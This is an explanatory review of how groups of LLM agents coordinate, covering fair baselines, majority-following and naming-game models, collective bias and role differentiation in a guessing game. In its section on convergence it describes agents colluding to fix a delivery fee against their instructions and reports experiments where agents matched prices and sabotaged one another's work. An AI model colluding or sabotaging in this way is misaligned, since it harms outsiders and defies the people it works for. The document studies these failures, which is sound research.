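# When groups of AI agents coordinate well and when they do not: conditions, structures and evidence

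## What counts as a constructive outcome in a group of AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers text with more text. An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools to act, over many steps, towards a goal that someone has set for it. To make one, a developer wraps the model in code that supplies the goal, passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a "harness".

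People increasingly run such agents in groups. Each agent works in its own context, the text that the model can take into account when it chooses its next step. Other agents learn what it has read or concluded only if it sends them a message or leaves a trace where they all look, such as a file, a calendar or a budget. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a commercial programming tool, describes teams in which each agent has a mailbox, agents claim jobs from a common task list, and a team lead (one agent that directs or advises the others) hands out work. Other groups have no lead. These include peer-to-peer teams, whose members exchange messages, and groups of agents that belong to different people and interact only because they draw on the same resource.

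Suppose four shops share two vans. Each shop has an agent that must get ten parcels to customers by evening. The agents can message one another, and all four can read and edit the booking sheet for the vans.

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that nobody told any agent to produce and that testing one agent alone would not reveal. If each of four agents books a van for eight o'clock when tested alone, then four eight o'clock bookings from the group are not emergent. But suppose the agents show no preference between the vans when tested alone, and after a week together they always leave the second van to whoever books last. That pattern is emergent. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), no definition of emergence is generally accepted, but any claim of emergence needs at least a shorter description of the whole that still predicts what the whole will do. "The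 last to book takes the second van" meets this requirement, because one can use it to predict the next day's bookings without reading any of the agents' messages.

Training data makes it harder to show that a convention arose between agents. Language models are trained on many descriptions of queues, taxes and traffic rules, so the convention may already have been present in each agent. Van Duijn and colleagues raise this concern about simulated societies in general. The obvious check is to test single agents first, but this detects only what an agent does unprompted when alone. Groups also do not always develop a common pattern. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), 25 agents each drew on one patch of a canvas they could all see, and they produced a collage of careful, unrelated drawings.

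### Whether agents agree and whether the result is good

Agents converge when their choices, beliefs or plans come to fit together, and diverge when these stay or move apart. Both terms are neutral, and much confusion about groups of agents comes from treating agreement as success.

Agreement among agents can be useful, mistaken or harmful. The four shops' agents may settle on one timetable, in which the first van serves the north and east of the town and the second serves the south and west, so both leave full and on time. But they may just as smoothly agree on something false. If all four consult the same old map, which shows a closed bridge as open, each will confirm the others' route and both vans will spend the morning at the barrier. The agents may also agree on something profitable that harms other people. For example, all four may quote a delivery fee of nine euros instead of competing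 for customers at five, as their instructions require. This is collusion, coordination among agents that benefits them or their task at the expense of outsiders or against the rules.

Differences in what agents do can also help or harm the group. They help when agents divide the labour, with one checking road closures, another weighing parcels, a third working out the loading order and the fourth asking customers when they will be home. They also help when agents search more widely. For example, two look for routes along the ring road and two through the centre, and the group keeps the shorter plan. Differences do harm when they lead to deadlock. Two agents may each have a bulky order that needs both vans at once, and if each has booked one van and waits for the other to give way, neither van moves. In other harmful cases, an agent repeatedly deletes a rival's booking and the rival restores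 it, or all four agents draft timetables that do not fit one another, drop them, and let the vans leave half empty.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that produced all four combinations. When agents searched software for security flaws, they specialised in different kinds of flaw. Agents selling the same goods matched prices to the penny. Agents told to rewrite one program in three different languages sabotaged each other's work, and some of those groups later negotiated a truce.

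A group can converge in one respect while diverging in another, so the labels only make sense when it is clear what they describe. The shops' agents that divide up the work have converged on who does what, but diverged in what they do. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a guessing game in which the agents' numbers must add up to a hidden target. If every agent corrects its guess in the same way, the total swings from too high to too low and back. Riedl concludes that a group needs both a shared objective and contributions that complement one another, which matches research on human teams.

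It also matters why a group failed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common goal, conflict is failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ, and collusion is unwelcome cooperation. Miscoordination and conflict both look like harmful difference from outside, but they probably call for different repairs. A better message channel may be enough to fix miscoordination, but it leaves the cause of a conflict in place and can make collusion easier. The bridge on the old map fits none of these categories well, because no one's goals were at fault. Hammond and colleagues treat such errors separately, as correlated failures among agents that are too similar.

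### Fair baselines

A constructive outcome is a group result that is better than a fair baseline on a stated measure and does not come at the expense of outsiders. The condition about outsiders excludes the nine-euro fee, no matter how much the shops earn from it. The measure needs stating because different measures can disagree. Thirty parcels on time is a respectable total, but if that means ten parcels for each of three shops and none for the fourth, the result looks worse when measured by the number of satisfied shops.

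Researchers judge groups against three main baselines:

- One agent with the same total budget. Budget usually means tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write and by which providers charge. When this one agent serves every user, or does the whole task in a single context, it is a coordinator.
- The same agents working apart, with no messages between them. For questions with one right answer, this often becomes several independent attempts followed by a majority vote.
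- The best achievable result, which a researcher can calculate if the task is small enough.

Here are invented results for the vans, each of which can deliver at most 18 of the 40 parcels in a day.

| Arrangement | Tokens spent on planning | Parcels delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one short attempt | 100,000 | 26 |
| Four agents without messages | 400,000 | 22 |
| Four agents with messages | 400,000 | 30 |
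| Coordinator with the team's total budget | 400,000 | 33 |
| Best achievable | – | 36 |

How good the communicating team's thirty parcels look depends on the comparison. The team delivered four more than the single short attempt, and many reports of successful teams have stopped there. It delivered eight more than the silent agents, so the messages helped these four agents. But it delivered three fewer than the coordinator, so shops that are free to choose should use one agent. The total was 83% of what the vans could carry.

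Such reversals also occur outside invented tables. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents shared a computing budget on behalf of different researchers. Peer-to-peer teams built on Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, achieved 30% of the best possible value, more than the 7% for silent teams but less than half of the coordinator's 64%.

Budgets rarely match exactly, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for such cases. A team can be credited with a gain only against a baseline that used at least as many resources, while a gain is ruled out if a baseline did as well or better with no more resources than the team. The short attempt in the table used a quarter of the team's tokens, so comparing the team with it cannot establish a gain. If the coordinator had delivered 31 parcels after 200,000 tokens, however, that result would have been enough to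 rule one out.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, communicating systems had beaten a single pass by one model, and the studies had also recorded a second baseline of several independent samples. The systems' advantage disappeared against this second baseline in 53 of the 123 comparisons. However, only about 15 of those 53 original wins had been clearly distinguishable from statistical noise. Most of the nine studies were also sceptical audits, so the count does not measure how often teams help in general.

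There is also a theoretical reason to take the single agent seriously. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write *Y* for the right answer, *C* for the full context available to one agent, and *M* for the messages that a team produces from that context. Because *M* comes entirely from *C*, it cannot hold more information about the answer:

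$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reader of the whole context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to match or beat a single agent when this happens or when the team uses more computation. The argument also depends on one agent being able to have the whole context, and the shops may refuse to pool their customer lists. The coordinator is then not a real alternative, but comparing the team with it still shows how much the team loses because its information is divided. Comparing the team with the silent team shows how much the messages help.

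### Structural conditions that recur

As Anthropic concludes from its experiments, coordination does not follow from the intelligence of individual agents. The conditions that researchers vary therefore mostly concern the group:

- Group size. Another agent adds working capacity and also adds correspondence. Four agents form 6 possible pairs; fifty form 1,225.
- Communication topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom. All the shops' agents may write to all, or only to a lead, or to nobody, in which case the booking sheet is their one point of contact.
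- Who decides. It may be a team lead, a majority, whoever edits the sheet last, or no one.
- Likeness of the agents. Copies of one model tend to choose alike in like situations. This helps them meet on a common plan and hinders them when they need to spread out or to notice one another's mistakes.
- Incentives, meaning what each agent's instructions or training reward. An agent that must deliver its own ten parcels has reason to book a van early and keep it. An agent that answers for all forty does not.
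- Spread of information. If every agent has received the same material, messages cannot add information about the answer, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves, though the exchange may still help as extra computation. If one agent alone knows that the bridge is closed, everything depends on whether it mentions the fact and whether the others act on it.
- Dependence between subtasks. Four districts can have four planners. A loading order in which each parcel limits where the next can go is much harder to share out.

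The last condition seems to matter a great deal. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) changed the structure of the team while keeping tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. Compared with a single agent, the teams' performance ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning in which each step constrains the next. An average over those tasks would be little help in deciding whether to set up a team.

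### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as how the time to reach agreement grows with the number of agents if each one copies a random neighbour. It can cover groups so large that nobody could afford to run them. Only measurement can show whether language models behave as the assumptions require.

Controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one condition, keeps the rest the same and repeats the run many times, give the best evidence about causes. But the tasks are small and artificial, often games with a known solution, and the results may depend on how the instructions are worded. There is a further reason for doubt when researchers use simulated societies of agents to learn about people, and van Duijn and colleagues would treat the results of such simulations as hypotheses to test in the field.

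Trials of working teams measure something closer to what users care about, such as whether software runs or patients get appointments. They show whether a whole arrangement works but give much weaker evidence about why, because roles, prompts, message rules and spending tend to change together. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on ten sets of tasks and found gains on some and losses on others. It states that it measures complete configurations and cannot isolate the effect of the number of agents. Runs also differ, because a small variation in one agent's output spreads to all the agents that read it.

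Field records, such as logs of agents working on a public platform, contain events that no experimenter would have thought to stage, with real stakes and at full scale. They can prove that something happens but seldom show how often, because striking incidents are more likely to be published than uneventful periods. They also usually lack a comparison with what one agent, or the same agents working separately, would have done.

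## Mathematical models of agreement, checked against language models

Physicists can calculate when a system whose parts keep adjusting to one another settles into a common state. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured how agents built on ten language models adjust to one another.

De Marzo and colleagues made each group from copies of one model and had the agents choose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. Half the agents started with each letter. A program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asked which letter it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier choices and received no reward for agreeing. Meaningful options would have spoiled the test, because language models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". The models had slight preferences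 even between k and z, which the researchers cancelled by swapping the letters at random during the run.

### The majority force

The majority's lead, *m*, is the difference between the two camps as a share of the whole group:

$$m = \frac{N_k - N_z}{N}$$

where *N*ₖ and *N*_z are the numbers of agents that hold k and z, and *N* is the size of the group. If 55 of 100 agents hold k, *m* is 0.1. A tie gives 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The researchers recorded how often an agent chose k at each value of *m*. For nine of the ten models, the probability closely followed one formula:

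$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, a number that differs from model to model. An agent with β = 0 picks either option with equal probability, while one with a very large β joins the majority every time, however narrow the lead. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, which leaned slightly against narrow majorities. The same formula describes how atoms line up in a simple model of a magnet, so De Marzo and colleagues could use existing results from physics.

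The rule for one agent determines what happens to the group. Count each k as +1 and each z as −1. An agent that chooses again contributes +1 with probability *P* and −1 with probability 1 − *P*, which averages 2*P* − 1, or tanh(β*m*). Once every agent has chosen again, the lead is therefore about tanh(β*m*), and it stops changing only where

$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

A tie always satisfies this equation, but it may not last. When *m* is small, tanh(β*m*) is almost exactly β*m*, so each round of choices multiplies the lead by β. The lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1.

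In the group where 55 of 100 agents hold k, an agent that chooses again picks k with a probability of 57.4% if β = 1.5. This is higher than k's current share of 55%, so the number of agents holding k grows. If β = 0.8, the probability is 54.0%, and the number shrinks. The table shows how the lead changes over time, assuming for simplicity that all agents choose again at once in each round.

| Round | Lead with β = 1.5 | Lead with β = 0.8 |
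|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Eventually | 0.86 | 0 |

In the experiment, the agents chose one at a time and the lead fluctuated, but the end points are the same. Because the groups started from a tie, chance decided which letter got the first small lead.

### The critical group size

A lead of 0.86 means that 93% of the agents hold the same letter while a changing 7% hold the other. De Marzo and colleagues count a group as coordinated only when it is unanimous, and unanimity takes a stronger force. In an otherwise unanimous group, an agent that chooses again still picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents therefore contains about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, and this number falls below one when

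$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations around the equilibrium. The threshold is a majority force of about 2.0 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group of 1,000. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with group size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice never reach unanimity.

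In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, within an average of ten choices per agent. Agents built on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, even though a larger group needs a stronger one. The critical group size is the size at which the force a group has equals the force it needs. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In another run, 150 Llama agents faced a series of decisions, and whenever they failed to agree, the group split along the line of disagreement. This continued until the fragments were small enough to stay together; one lasting fragment had 25 members.

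The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and De Marzo and colleagues found the same pattern with five other tests. However, the trend is based on few models, and their critical sizes scatter widely around it. GPT-4o's was less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, although the tested version of GPT-4o is dated a month later.

The results for about 1,000 agents attracted the most attention when the study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. For GPT-4 Turbo, the evidence at that size is thin because the agreement time comes from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above 3.5 at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so its limit is above that size. The title's "human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, the 150 to 300 people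 with whom a person can supposedly maintain stable relationships. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the number is disputed and that people in such groups have relationships, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents saw only a list of letters. De Marzo told Öz that the study did not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. Larger working teams also have other problems, such as falling participation.

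### Does the limit lie in reading the list?

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation of the critical size, which is that it reflects how well an agent can detect a narrow majority in a long list. Itkin put De Marzo's question to six models, including newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. When three quarters of the list held one letter, the agents followed the majority at every list length. Only their response to narrow majorities weakened as the list grew, and this happened in just some of the models. When Itkin added the count of each letter to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size.

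This is good evidence that GPT-4o can fail to reflect a narrow majority in its choice, but not that it is unable to read the list. When Itkin asked it which letter was more common, its performance did not decline as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues had run a similar check on lists in which each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the entries. With 501 entries, GPT-3.5 Turbo named the more common letter 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, yet it could not coordinate in groups of 20. These models apparently can count when the question calls for it, but do not do so reliably when asked which opinion they want to support. Whatever the explanation, a designer who wants a large group to agree can easily address the problem by supplying the count.

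Itkin also concludes that three of the six models have no critical size, but this disagreement is partly about definitions. Itkin sets the threshold at β = 1, where a lasting majority becomes possible, while De Marzo and colleagues set it at ½ ln *N*, where unanimity becomes possible. DeepSeek had a majority force of about 1.9 at every group size. Its groups can therefore grow without limit by Itkin's standard, but by De Marzo's they stop being reliably unanimous at about 45 agents, because more agents make more slips even if each reads the list equally well at any length. At this majority force, the equation gives a lead of about 0.95, which means that about 97% of the group agrees, and that would be enough for many purposes.

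Itkin's objection explains much of the decline in majority force in some models, but unanimity would still be limited if the force did not decline. The two sets of group sizes are not comparable. Itkin's figure for GPT-4o is about 900 agents, while De Marzo's is 80, and Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates the majority force in small groups.

### The naming game

De Marzo's agents see the whole group, but agents deployed by different people are more likely to meet a few at a time. The standard model for that situation is the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) sets out the classical rules. Each simulated agent keeps a list of names. In each meeting, a speaker says one of its names to a hearer. If the hearer already has that name on its list, both agents delete all their other names.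 Otherwise, the hearer adds the name to its list. After enough meetings, the whole population has the same single name.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the fixed rules with language models. In the main experiment, a program drew two agents at random from a population of 24, and each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed what had happened in its last five encounters but did not mention the population, so no agent had any reason to seek agreement beyond the next encounter.

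All four models reached a common letter, three of them by round 15. Populations of 200 and populations with a choice of 26 letters also agreed.

There are two objections to treating this result as surprising. Barrie and Törnberg argued that language models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter will win. They also asked the models how many players they faced, and every model assumed a single partner. Under that assumption, the best plan is to keep the first letter that works, which would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises the other objection, that the points reward matching and researchers have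 known since the 1990s that such rewards produce conventions. The reply deals well with which letter wins, but it does less to show that agreement itself is interesting, since the agents were rewarded for matching.

An even simpler cause of agreement is a habit that the agents already share. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents built on five models matched in every one of their first twenty encounters because they always chose the name at the top of the list, not because they had formed a convention. Ashery and colleagues had guarded against this by shuffling the letters for every agent at every encounter.

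### How neutral agents form a biased group

If ten letters are equally good, a population should settle on each about a tenth of the time. Ashery's populations settled on some letters far more often than others. This was partly because single agents already had favourites, but groups also had favourites where single agents had none. This second effect is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equally good options more often than its members' own preferences explain.

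Ashery and colleagues traced one case with the letters Q and M and agents built on Llama 3.1. With an empty memory, an agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. After a match it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. A preference for M appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M with a probability of 85%. With the letters swapped, the probability of going back to Q was only 45%. Over all the likely histories, the chance of choosing M at the third encounter was 56%. Agents that favoured M then gave their later partners more experience of M, which strengthened the preference.

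An agent with an empty memory thus shows no sign of the bias, although the bias is already present in how the same agent responds to a mixed history. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models with every possible memory. They reduced the game to two words and kept the memory of five encounters. Each encounter can go four ways, so an agent can have 1,365 different memories, counting those with fewer than five encounters. For each memory, they recorded the probability that a model would choose each word. A program could then simulate thousands of agents by looking up these probabilities, and the simulations agreed closely with runs that used the models themselves. One can therefore predict the group's behaviour from a single agent, provided that one tests it with every possible memory and then simulates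 the encounters between many such agents.

Flint and colleagues applied the method to eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Chinese developer Qwen. They chose words with known social associations, such as "man" and "woman", but the words referred to nothing in the game and either would have earned the points. In populations of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

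- It amplified them. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often still.
- It created them. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It reversed them. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, and their groups settled on "gay".

In the classical naming game, groups of biased agents only amplify their bias. Groups of language models can also reverse it, because each agent chooses with an empty memory only once, and its later choices, which depend on what it remembers, can lean the other way. The direction of the group's bias also varies between models. Single agents of all four models had almost the same attitude to "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

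### Why large groups become predictable

The larger the population, the more often the same word won. These are the results for GPT-4o agents, which had no individual preference between the two words:

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" rather than "White" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, one or two chance matches fill every memory with the same word, so the agents agree before small asymmetries in their responses can affect the outcome. In a group of a thousand, chance matches for the two words nearly cancel out, so the outcome depends mostly on the agents' average tendency.

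Flint and colleagues describe that average tendency with a mean-field model, which ignores individual agents and follows only the share of the population in each memory state. If *xₖ* is the share with memory *k*, it changes according to

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The first term counts the agents that leave state *k* because a new encounter changes their memory. The double sum counts those that enter it. In that sum, *xᵢxⱼ* is the chance that an agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j*, and *Pₖ(i, j)* is the probability that the first agent has memory *k* afterwards. The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same outcome.

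A population normally ends with everyone using one word or everyone using the other. The starting points that lead to an outcome are called its basin of attraction. All agents begin with an empty memory, so every population starts at the same point, which lies in the basin of what Flint and colleagues call the strong word. Chance in the first few encounters can move a small population into the other basin, while a large population stays close to the path that the equation describes.

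The population size at which the outcome becomes certain depends on the model and the words. For Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", the outcome was certain with just 2 agents. For Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still mattered in populations of around 10,000. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested this model with five agents would have missed it. For two Llama word pairs, however, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", large populations kept using both words and never settled on one.

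This threshold has nearly the opposite effect to De Marzo's critical group size. A group that sees everyone's choice stops reaching unanimity above De Marzo's critical size, while a group that can agree always settles on the same word above Flint's threshold. Agents in the naming game remember earlier encounters and gain points by matching, which helps to explain why larger groups still agree. Flint and colleagues also use a more lenient standard, treating a population as agreed once 98% of recent encounters are matches.

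People usually call a practice conventional because it could have been otherwise, like driving on the left, so a predictable outcome fits the word "convention" poorly. *In Search of Machine Normativity* takes variation between runs as one of its criteria for a norm and concludes that populations above the threshold fail it. On this view, when a large group of identical agents always ends up with the same word, the result is evidence about their underlying model.

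Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested whether these results hold when agents can meet only certain others. They placed Flint's simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when any agent could meet any other. The same word won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, but GPT-4o agents switched from agreeing on "she" to agreeing on "he" on the sparsest network. Llama agents also reached agreement on sparse networks for one of the two word pairs that otherwise stayed mixed.

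In the DeGroot model, another classical model, each member of a network repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, so the starting opinions determine the final one. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange written messages and scored the opinions in them. The structure of the network predicted how fast the agents converged but not their final opinion, which depended mostly on the topic and the model's built-in leanings and hardly at all on their starting opinions.

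### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds on to its convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful encounters with one letter, then added some committed agents that always used the other letter. The whole population switched to the committed agents' letter if there were enough of them; otherwise, the majority kept its own letter and both stayed in use.

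The share of committed agents needed to overturn a population's letter ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority, for the older Llama 2. Overturning the strong letter, the one that tends to win from an empty start, took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. Llama 3.1 populations that began with the weak letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In terms of basins, a population using the weak letter is close to the edge of its basin, so a small push moves it into the strong letter's basin.

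Experiments with people have put the critical share at 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. In the *Benchmarking* study, six committed agents among 24, also 25%, converted a population in 162 encounters. The spread in Ashery's results suggests that no single percentage will hold for language models. Passaro and colleagues found that fewer committed agents are needed when they are well connected in the network. They also found that, for most models, a population with a network structure is easier to convert than one in which anyone can meet anyone.

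### Unequal options, mixed groups and newer models

Both games use options of equal worth, so any agreement is as good as any other. Real choices seldom have this property. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took a step towards them by repeating the majority experiment with 100 pairs of opinions that agents do not regard as equal. The old rule needed one more term:

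$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

The bias *h* works like an extra lead for the option the model prefers. If *h* is 0.1, agents treat a tie as they would otherwise treat a 55–45 split. When the majority force is strong and the bias is weak, the equation has a second stable solution, in which nearly all agents support the option they would not have chosen from a tie. With β = 1.5 this can happen if the bias is below about 0.14, and with β = 3 if it is below about 0.43. A stronger tendency to follow the majority therefore makes it easier for a group to get stuck on that option, even though it also helps the group agree.

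The experiments confirmed this. Groups of 50 agents built on Google's Gemma 3 always moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between it and "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed there. For "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the bias was strong enough to determine the outcome whatever the starting split. Gemma 3 groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Because these are matters of preference with no right answer, none of these studies measures how often a group agrees on a wrong one.

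Nearly all the populations consist of copies of a single model, which Flint and colleagues list as a limitation. Agents that belong to different people will often run on different models, and Flint and colleagues' results show why this matters. If Qwen groups drift towards "her" and GPT groups towards "his", the equation for either model alone does not predict what a group containing both will do.

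Many of the models are also old. De Marzo's original ten date from 2023 and 2024, and Ashery's four include Llama 2. The group sizes found for them, 30 agents or 80, are therefore poor guides to current models. The form of the rule has held up better, since it also fitted most of the nine models and 100 opinion pairs in De Marzo's second study. Itkin's measurements suggest that the limits have changed a lot, because Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities at every list length. Nobody has yet shown whether the thresholds in the naming game would also differ with such models.

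## Experiments on dividing up a task without talking

The agents in the last section succeeded by choosing the same thing. Many tasks instead need agents to do different things that add up, as when four shops' vans should each cover a different part of town. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced a simple test of this ability for people, and Riedl's guessing game is a version of it for language models. A program picks a hidden target number. In each round, every player submits a whole number from 0 to 50 without seeing the others' numbers, and the program tells everyone whether the total is too high, too low or correct. All players want the same outcome, so failure is due to miscoordination, not conflict.

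### Why identical corrections fail

A single player could find the target quickly by binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. Suppose four agents all do this and the target is 70.

| Round | Each agent's number | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 48 | Too low |
| 3 | 18 | 72 | Too high |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | Too low |
| 5 | 16 | 64 | Too low |
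| 6 | 17 | 68 | Too low |

In round 2, each agent lowers its number by only 13, but together they take 52 off a total that was 30 too high. The swings get smaller, and after round 6 each agent has seen that 17 is too low and 18 is too high. The group still cannot win, because four equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of four, and 70 is not a multiple of four.

At least one agent has to behave differently from the others. If three agents stay at 17 while the fourth goes up by one each round, the total reaches 69 in round 7 and 70 in round 8. Riedl wrote simple bots that all play binary search, and their groups generally failed unless the target was divisible by the number of bots.

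### Redundancy and synergy

Riedl wanted to know whether ten agents playing this game form a working group or are just ten separate players with the same feedback. The method, partial information decomposition, sorts the information that several sources carry about an outcome. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish three kinds:

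- Redundant information is available from each source. Two thermometers in one room both show whether it is warm, so the second adds nothing.
- Unique information is available from one source only.
- Synergistic information is available only from the combination. If a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, the position of one switch reveals nothing about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together settle it.

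For two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ and an outcome *Y*, the total is

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Researchers can measure how much each source predicts alone and how much both predict together. These three measurements are too few to determine four unknowns, so researchers must also define one of the unknowns. They commonly set redundancy equal to the information in the less informative source. Each thermometer alone gives one bit (warm or cold) and both together still give one bit, so redundancy is 1 and synergy is 0. Each switch alone gives nothing and both together give one bit, so redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1. Other definitions can give different amounts of synergy for the same group, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that none is best for every purpose.

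In the guessing game, the sources are two agents' current numbers, coded as high or low, and the outcome is the same two agents' next numbers. Riedl calculated synergy for each of the 45 pairs in a group of ten and took the median. Riedl also tested whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate numbers do. A third test measured how well the numbers of any three agents jointly predict the group's next error, which indicates how closely the agents are aligned with the common goal.

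Agents can seem to adapt to one another when they are only reacting to the same feedback. To rule this out, Riedl repeated the calculations on shuffled data and counted only the excess over the shuffled result. One kind of shuffle swaps the numbers between agents within each round, which preserves the totals but destroys any lasting roles. Another rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which preserves the agents' identities but breaks longer links over time. Riedl also used the binary-search bots as a baseline because they only react to feedback.

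### Personas and thinking about others

In preliminary runs with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt gave a persona and told the agent to think about what others might guess, consider their roles and complement them. All three prompts told agents to start with binary search, which fails when every agent uses it.

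The prompts changed how the groups behaved. Personas produced lasting differences between agents, with some guessing consistently higher than others, and the instruction to think about others made these differences more common. Three agents' numbers predicted the group's next error only with that instruction. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

The evidence for synergy is also less clear than the evidence for alignment. Pairs showed significant synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the instruction to think about others. In a stricter analysis, which coded the numbers at three levels and used the bots as the baseline, only groups with that instruction showed synergy. About 3.5% of groups individually passed the test that uses the group's error, fewer than the 5% expected by chance alone, so the case for emergence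 on that test depends on statistics pooled over many groups.

Riedl repeated the experiment with 100 groups for each prompt and each of four other models. These are the shares of groups that found the target:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
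| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

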